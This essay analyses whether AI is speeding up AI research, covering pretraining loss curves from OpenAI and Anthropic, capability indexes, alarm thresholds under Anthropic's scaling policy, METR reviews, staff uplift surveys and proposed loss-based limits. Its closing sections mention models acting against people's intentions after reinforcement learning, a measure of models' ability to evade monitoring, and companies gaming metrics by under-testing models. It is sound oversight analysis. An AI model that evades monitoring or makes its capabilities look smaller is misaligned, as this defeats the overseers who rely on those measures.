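*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) provides a partial test. Ivanov took the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured their losses on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses were closely correlated across the models, and Ivanov concludes that testing on code rather than other text doesn't matter much.

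This weakens the objection but does not remove it. Each of Ivanov's three sets combined three sources. Single sources did not always agree as strongly, and OpenAI's sample is a single source. Ivanov's models also come from other companies, which may not have changed their training data in the same way or at the same time.

Larsen and colleagues add that the measured loss could shift if a company started training its models to predict several tokens at once or to fill in gaps. In an extreme case, a model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Such errors can make a model look worse than it is, so they could also have hidden some progress since February.

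### Anthropic's milder curve

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December 2026. METR thinks it also shows loss falling faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's curve does. METR thinks part of the difference may come from earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies use different test data, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the curves but not their levels.

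This comparison favours gw's account of OpenAI. Anthropic had no long pause in pretraining to recover from, and its curve bends less. METR credits AI with most of the acceleration at Anthropic, so if AI-assisted research were the main cause at both companies, Anthropic's curve should show a break at least as clear as OpenAI's.

A pause can't explain the bend that Anthropic does show. One possible explanation is that its Mythos models are larger than its earlier ones, which would lower the loss by itself. The obvious alternative is that AI is helping with the research. The bend is so slight that it may be too early to choose between these explanations.

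### Why the capability indexes did not bend

If OpenAI's base models suddenly improved several times faster, its finished models should have improved faster too. But METR found no break in early 2026 in either the ECI or its own capability index, the MCI, which it used in Kinniment and colleagues' November update. Conversely, OpenAI's loss was hardly moving in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and, in Epoch AI's analysis, the ECI sped up. Nostalgebraist traces that speedup to OpenAI's models in particular.

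Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested an explanation in a note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from producing more output, for example by reasoning at greater length. Increasing the gain from extra output can raise benchmark scores while loss stays the same. The mix of these two kinds of improvement in OpenAI's models has changed over time, and both indexes measure their combined effect because they let a model use as much output as helps it.

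In a made-up example, OpenAI gains 15 index points in 2025, all from better use of reasoning. In 2026, it gains 8 points from better base models and 7 from reasoning. The index rises by 15 points in both years, so it doesn't show that more than half of the 2026 progress came from a new source.

This explanation requires gains from reasoning to have slowed at about the time that gains from pretraining picked up. That timing may not be a coincidence, because pretraining and reinforcement learning compete for the same chips and staff, so a company that returns to pretraining may well have less of both for reinforcement learning. Easy gains from reinforcement learning may also have been running out, which would have given OpenAI a reason to return to pretraining.

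Ivanov's data support the idea that capability gains come from both lower pretraining loss and improvements that leave the loss unchanged. Among the open-weight reasoning models, the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of their progress did not come from lower loss in their base models. For OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly all of the progress must have come from improvements other than lower loss.

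The note's claim is still a hypothesis, and METR describes its notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports. The hypothesis would be fairly simple to test. If it is right, models from 2026 should improve unusually fast on benchmarks that allow only a short answer and no reasoning, where only better prediction can help. Scoring the same models at several fixed output lengths would show how much prediction and reasoning each contributed.

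The indexes may also have sped up by too little to notice. Nine months passed between February and the publication of OpenAI's losses. In that time, an analyst who knew the old trend could reliably detect an acceleration of about 1.6 times on a capability index like the one in the earlier examples. A smaller acceleration would probably be hard to distinguish from the scatter. The lack of a visible change is therefore consistent with a modest effect on capability, but not with one anywhere near a factor of seven.

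### The figures that would settle it

OpenAI's chart plots loss against time. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which OpenAI has not published. If all 13 models lay close to a single curve, compute would explain nearly all the differences in loss, including the flat years. If the models since February lay well below the earlier models' curve, OpenAI would have found better methods or better data.

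Such a plot could not show whether people or AI had found the improvements. To determine that, outsiders would need to know when OpenAI discovered its main improvements and how much its researchers were using AI at the time. Several other unpublished figures would help to distinguish between the explanations.

| Unpublished figure | If OpenAI caught up after a pause | If AI sped up research | If the test or the training data is responsible |
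|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of each model | Flat for two years, then a steep rise | No rise large enough to explain the drop | No rise large enough to explain the drop |
| Dates of the main improvements | Mostly 2024 and 2025 | Mostly 2026 | Few major improvements |
| Loss per character on other kinds of text | A similar drop | A similar drop | A much smaller drop |
| Loss of the next few base models | Falls more slowly once the backlog is gone | Keeps falling as fast or faster | Depends on further changes to the data |

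The last row needs some care because a fast decline in 2027 would be weak evidence for AI's contribution unless it were faster than OpenAI's compute could explain. In the example with a floor of 0.40, a company that has reached a loss of 0.76 and increases its effective compute tenfold a year will still lower its loss by about 0.11 in the next year without any help from AI, which is five times METR's old slope.

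Davidson's comparison would isolate the effect of better methods by training small models of several sizes with old and new methods, using the same compute for both. The range of sizes matters here because OpenAI seems to have adopted new methods and larger runs at the same time.

OpenAI probably has most of these results already, since companies run small experiments of this kind before they commit to a large model. But it may not release them. Pachocki writes that publishing even the losses took some consideration, because they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Competitors would learn considerably more from figures on compute and methods.

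## Deciding when to raise the alarm

Companies may never publish the figures needed to determine why progress sped up, so anyone who has to respond must act on weaker evidence. Waiting for certainty delays the response, since even a good public index takes about a year to show a doubling in the pace of progress clearly. But people soon stop listening to those who raise the alarm at every high score.

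### What one high score is worth

The capability index from the earlier examples rises 15 points a year with a scatter of 3 points. An analyst decides in advance to raise the alarm if the next model scores at least 5 points above the old trend. If the pace hasn't changed, the chance of a false alarm is about 5%. If the pace doubled six months ago, the model should score about 7.5 points above the old trend, and the chance of an alarm is about 80%.

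Suppose the analyst initially thought there was a 10% chance that the pace had doubled. Bayes' rule gives the new probability after a high score:

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.64

Out of 1,000 such situations, 100 involve a real doubling and 80 of those set off the alarm. The other 900 produce 45 false alarms. So 80 of the 125 alarms, or 64%, are correct, even though the test has a false-alarm rate of only 5%.

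| Possible change | Probability beforehand | After a high score | After a lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled six months ago | 10% | 64% | 2% |
| Doubled six months ago | 30% | 87% | 8% |
| Doubled three months ago | 10% | 43% | 7% |
| 1.3 times as fast for six months | 10% | 29% | 9% |

A lower score is good evidence against a doubling six months ago, but it says almost nothing about a 1.3-fold speed-up.

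These figures leave out other causes of a high score. If the analyst also sees a 10% chance that the company did one unusually large training run, and such a run would produce a high score as often as a doubling would, the probability of a doubling after a high score is only 40%.

The probability needed to justify acting depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Acting is worthwhile when the probability exceeds F / (F + M), where F is the harm from a false alarm and M is the harm from a missed one. If a missed alarm is four times as harmful, the threshold is 20%. If it is ten times as harmful, the threshold is 9%, and the analyst should act before seeing any score. A response that would do little harm if mistaken, such as asking a company for its records, therefore needs much less evidence than a pause in training.

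False alarms also add up. Someone who applies this test to four companies every quarter runs 16 tests a year and should expect almost one of them to give a false alarm if there is no acceleration.

### Twice as fast, or three times?

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets a threshold for automated research that the company's models can cross in two ways. The first is by becoming able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect capabilities improving at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it saw over an extended period before AI contributed much. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration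 if it continues.

Doubling the pace of progress means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, so it would now have to grow about 81-fold a year.

This wording allows an early alarm because Anthropic can act on a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed, and because AI's role only has to be plausible. However, using the fastest earlier period as the baseline makes the threshold harder to reach.

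Anthropic has changed its definition of the threshold several times. In a version from February 2026, the threshold was compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researcher productivity. In July, it added that AI's help does not count if overall progress stays steady or slows. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI kept it constant, the company would not have crossed the threshold, even though progress was twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, while the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway improvement. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

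METR and the Forecasting Research Institute used a higher threshold in their 2025 pilot survey. They asked whether, in any two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as much as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Because growth compounds, if effective compute grew ninefold a year in the earlier period, tripling that pace would mean growing 729-fold a year.

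The 8 AI experts in METR's survey gave this a median probability of 20%, and the 10 superforecasters, people with excellent records in general forecasting, gave it 8%. Both groups thought that improvements made after pretraining were the part of progress most likely to speed up sharply, and that the supply of compute was unlikely to accelerate much. The survey had only 18 participants, so these figures are a rough guide to informed opinion in mid-2025.

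### The baseline and the window

Whether to raise the alarm can depend on the baseline. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards. A rise of 25 points a year would be about three times the earlier rate but only about 1.6 times the later one.

| Baseline | Old pace (points a year) | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
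| Both periods together | about 11 | 2.2 |
| After April 2024 | 15.5 | 1.6 |

The pace has either tripled or less than doubled, depending on the row. The pilot's baseline ends before the 2024 speed-up, so it resembles the top row, while under Anthropic's rule, the bottom row applies. Anthropic's rule is better for detecting AI's influence because, against the older baseline, the arrival of reasoning models alone nearly doubled the pace, even though AI did little of the research behind them.

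For the bottom row, it is also hard to decide what counts as extended progress. A footnote in Anthropic's policy sets a minimum of three model generations but doesn't define how long a generation is. Three whole-number generations of Claude took more than two years, while three successive Opus versions can appear within six months. If a short burst counts as the fastest earlier period, the bar can be very high.

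The length of the window matters most when progress keeps accelerating. If the pace starts at its old level and doubles every year, the first 12-month period with twice the normal progress ends about a year and a half after the acceleration begins, when the pace is already 2.8 times the old one. The first two-year period with three times the normal progress ends a year later, when the pace is 5.5 times the old one. A long window gives fewer false alarms, but in this case the warning would come far too late.

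### A factor of 1.97

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how a threshold works in practice. The report, published on 14 August, covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR could also read the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the figures behind one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

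METR was right about the wording. No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the indicator has about the same margin of error as METR's AECI estimate, the chance that the true factor was above 2 is close to 50%. A company hides this uncertainty if it reports only whether its best estimate is above the threshold. It could instead publish the estimate, the range and the probability that the true factor crossed the threshold.

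METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. METR's review appeared on 5 November, almost four months after the period it covered. Cotra reports that in the same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

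The policy weakens the outside check by leaving the decision to Anthropic. Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a heavily redacted risk report only if it concludes that a model crosses the threshold, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. But outsiders would most like to check the cases where Anthropic concludes that a model has not crossed it. METR's autumn assessment went further than the policy required.

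### Signals that come before the trend

AI has to help researchers before it can improve the next model, so measuring that help directly could give a warning months before any capability index would.

The cleanest measure would be an uplift experiment, in which researchers do some randomly chosen tasks with AI and the rest without it. Such experiments become harder to run as the tools improve, because people who rely on AI may refuse to take part, or may hold back the tasks they would hate to do by hand. For example, ten tasks might each take ten hours without AI. If AI makes five of them five times as fast and the other five 1.25 times as fast, it cuts the total from 100 hours to 50, a twofold speedup. If participants hold back the five tasks on which AI helps most, the measured speedup is only 1.25-fold.

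Time is also hard to measure when one person supervises several agents at once, because the hours spent on different tasks overlap. The most valuable use of AI may be an experiment that nobody would have attempted without it, and the group working without AI will have no equivalent to compare it with. If a trial takes six months to run and analyse, the company will have already replaced the tools it tested by the time the results are ready.

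Surveys of staff are quick and cheap. Todd reports that in February 2026, Anthropic's researchers put their productivity gain from Opus 4.6 at a median of 2 times and a mean of 2.5 times. The average for Mythos Preview was 4 times. If people exaggerate by the same proportion each time, the rise between surveys is informative even though the level is not. But Anthropic changed its method, and by October the figure of about 12 times came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji.

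In another survey, Anthropic asked 18 researchers whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level colleague. One thought it already could, and four thought there was a 50% chance it could after three months of work on the tools around it. Nobody had thought this of Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents. With so few respondents, the result would change considerably if two of them changed their minds.

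METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey because its models had already passed most of the autonomy tests. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size, its framing and its poorly calibrated answers. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog proposed that outsiders write the questions companies ask their staff. Asking the same people the same questions every quarter would remove some of these faults with almost no effort.

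Testing AI on research tasks it completes alone avoids relying on people's opinions of their own productivity, but the existing tests are too easy. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Longer tasks are expensive to build because people have to attempt them too. For 20 projects that each take a month, with three human attempts at each, METR would have to pay for five years of skilled work.

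The forecasting pilot suggests that such tests could be worth the money. When METR asked participants to assume that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median probability of a threefold acceleration rose from 8% to 18%, close to the experts' median of 20.5%, which had hardly changed. Success on day-long tasks would have given neither group much new information, since many participants already expected it by 2027.

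### Todd's five indicators

An analyst can also combine several weak signals. In spring 2026, Todd listed five things to watch over the following three months:

- whether Mythos would reach a time horizon of about six hours at 80% success, which would be six months of progress in two;
- whether the next one or two major models would also be above the ECI trend;
- whether Anthropic's revenue would keep growing about tenfold a year or slow to OpenAI's rate;
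- whether better estimates of research uplift would appear;
- whether the price of computing power would keep rising.

The price of computing power is the least obvious of these signals. Renting an Nvidia H100 chip cost about $2 an hour, and Todd estimates that one chip can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If AI workers became as useful as office staff who earn $50 an hour, companies would bid up the price of the chips that run them. Prices had been falling by about 30% a year but then rose 30% in four months. The rise could also be a temporary result of customers using more coding agents, which would be evidence that AI is useful but not that it speeds up AI research.

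Todd concluded that it was too early to tell, partly because the uplift seemed too small. Todd cited Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that AI had actually made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, and estimated that this would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

Five indicators provide less evidence than they seem to. Suppose each is twice as likely to be positive if AI is accelerating research as if it is not. If all five are positive and independent, they raise the probability of acceleration from 10% to 78%. But a single strong model could lift both capability measures, and strong customer demand could lift both revenue and chip prices. If the five are worth only three independent signals, the probability rises to 47%.

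Todd named his indicators before the results came in, which is a great merit of his list. The list would be stronger with a cut-off for each indicator and a rule for mixed results. Without them, an analyst who finds three positive signs and two negative ones can argue for either conclusion.

### What outsiders need from companies

Most of the missing evidence already exists inside the companies. Anthropic showed METR a good deal of it, but the public has much less.

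| Data | What it would help to show | What the public has |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of unreleased models, and the dates when staff could use them | Progress before release, and whether research sped up after better tools arrived | Some scores on METR's chart for Anthropic |
| Compute for training and for experiments | How much of an acceleration comes from chips | Mostly outside estimates |
| Loss on a fixed text | Progress in pretraining | Curves from OpenAI and Anthropic |
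| Survey questions and individual answers | Whether reported uplift is growing | Mostly averages |

Several people have asked for these data. After OpenAI published its losses, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and every other leading developer to do the same, and Cotra hoped that they would. Anthropic published its curve within a week. Raschka wants losses plotted against compute, and Davidson wants companies to explain how they measure algorithmic progress. The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agreed that legislators should demand METR's full report.

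Companies withhold data mainly because it would help their competitors. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for carrying out the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The policy also allows redactions for legal reasons, public safety and privacy.

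McCandlish's argument has some force even for people who care only about safety, since publishing a method that speeds up research could spread the acceleration they fear. But the argument applies much better to methods than to figures such as total compute. A company could publish its compute as an index, with 2024 set to 100, to show growth without revealing the absolute amount. It could also publish the date on which staff received a new model without revealing how to build one. Another option is to give an outside reviewer the unredacted information, as Anthropic's policy promises for formal reviews, with narrow legal exceptions. That helps, though METR noted that its redacted assessment left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

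### Limits tied to a measure

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different use for its losses. The losses and other measurements would define the common limits that Pachocki wants AI companies to adopt. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports the idea.

A limit on a model's loss is easier to apply than a threshold for acceleration. Estimating an acceleration factor requires several models, a baseline and an argument about causes. A company can compare a single model's loss with a limit as soon as it has trained the model, even if nobody knows why progress is fast. A limit on loss also accounts for better methods, which a limit on compute would miss. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who prefers a limit on loss to one on compute for this reason.

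*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, summarises Kaplan's reply for Anthropic, which raised three objections to limiting pretraining by loss. First, loss doesn't measure what models learn through reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability measure, against 149 for o3, so a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. Second, companies could change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Third, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

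In Ivanov's data, about half of the progress in open-weight models did not come from lower loss, which gives a sense of how much the first objection matters. If the same held for the leading companies, a strict limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. The reduction could well be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

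The objection about gaming is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target. A company that publishes its loss only for information has little reason to make it look worse, but once a limit applies, reporting a worse figure lets it keep training. The distorted figures could hide a real speed-up.

Kaplan would add three measures to loss: the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Several measures are harder to game than one, but a developer can still make a finished model look less capable by testing it with poor instructions, or choose a baseline that makes the acceleration look smaller. Independent testers could make gaming harder by choosing the test text themselves, keeping it secret and replacing it regularly. They could also leave some measures out of the limits,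 so that at least one record of progress remains that no company gains by distorting.
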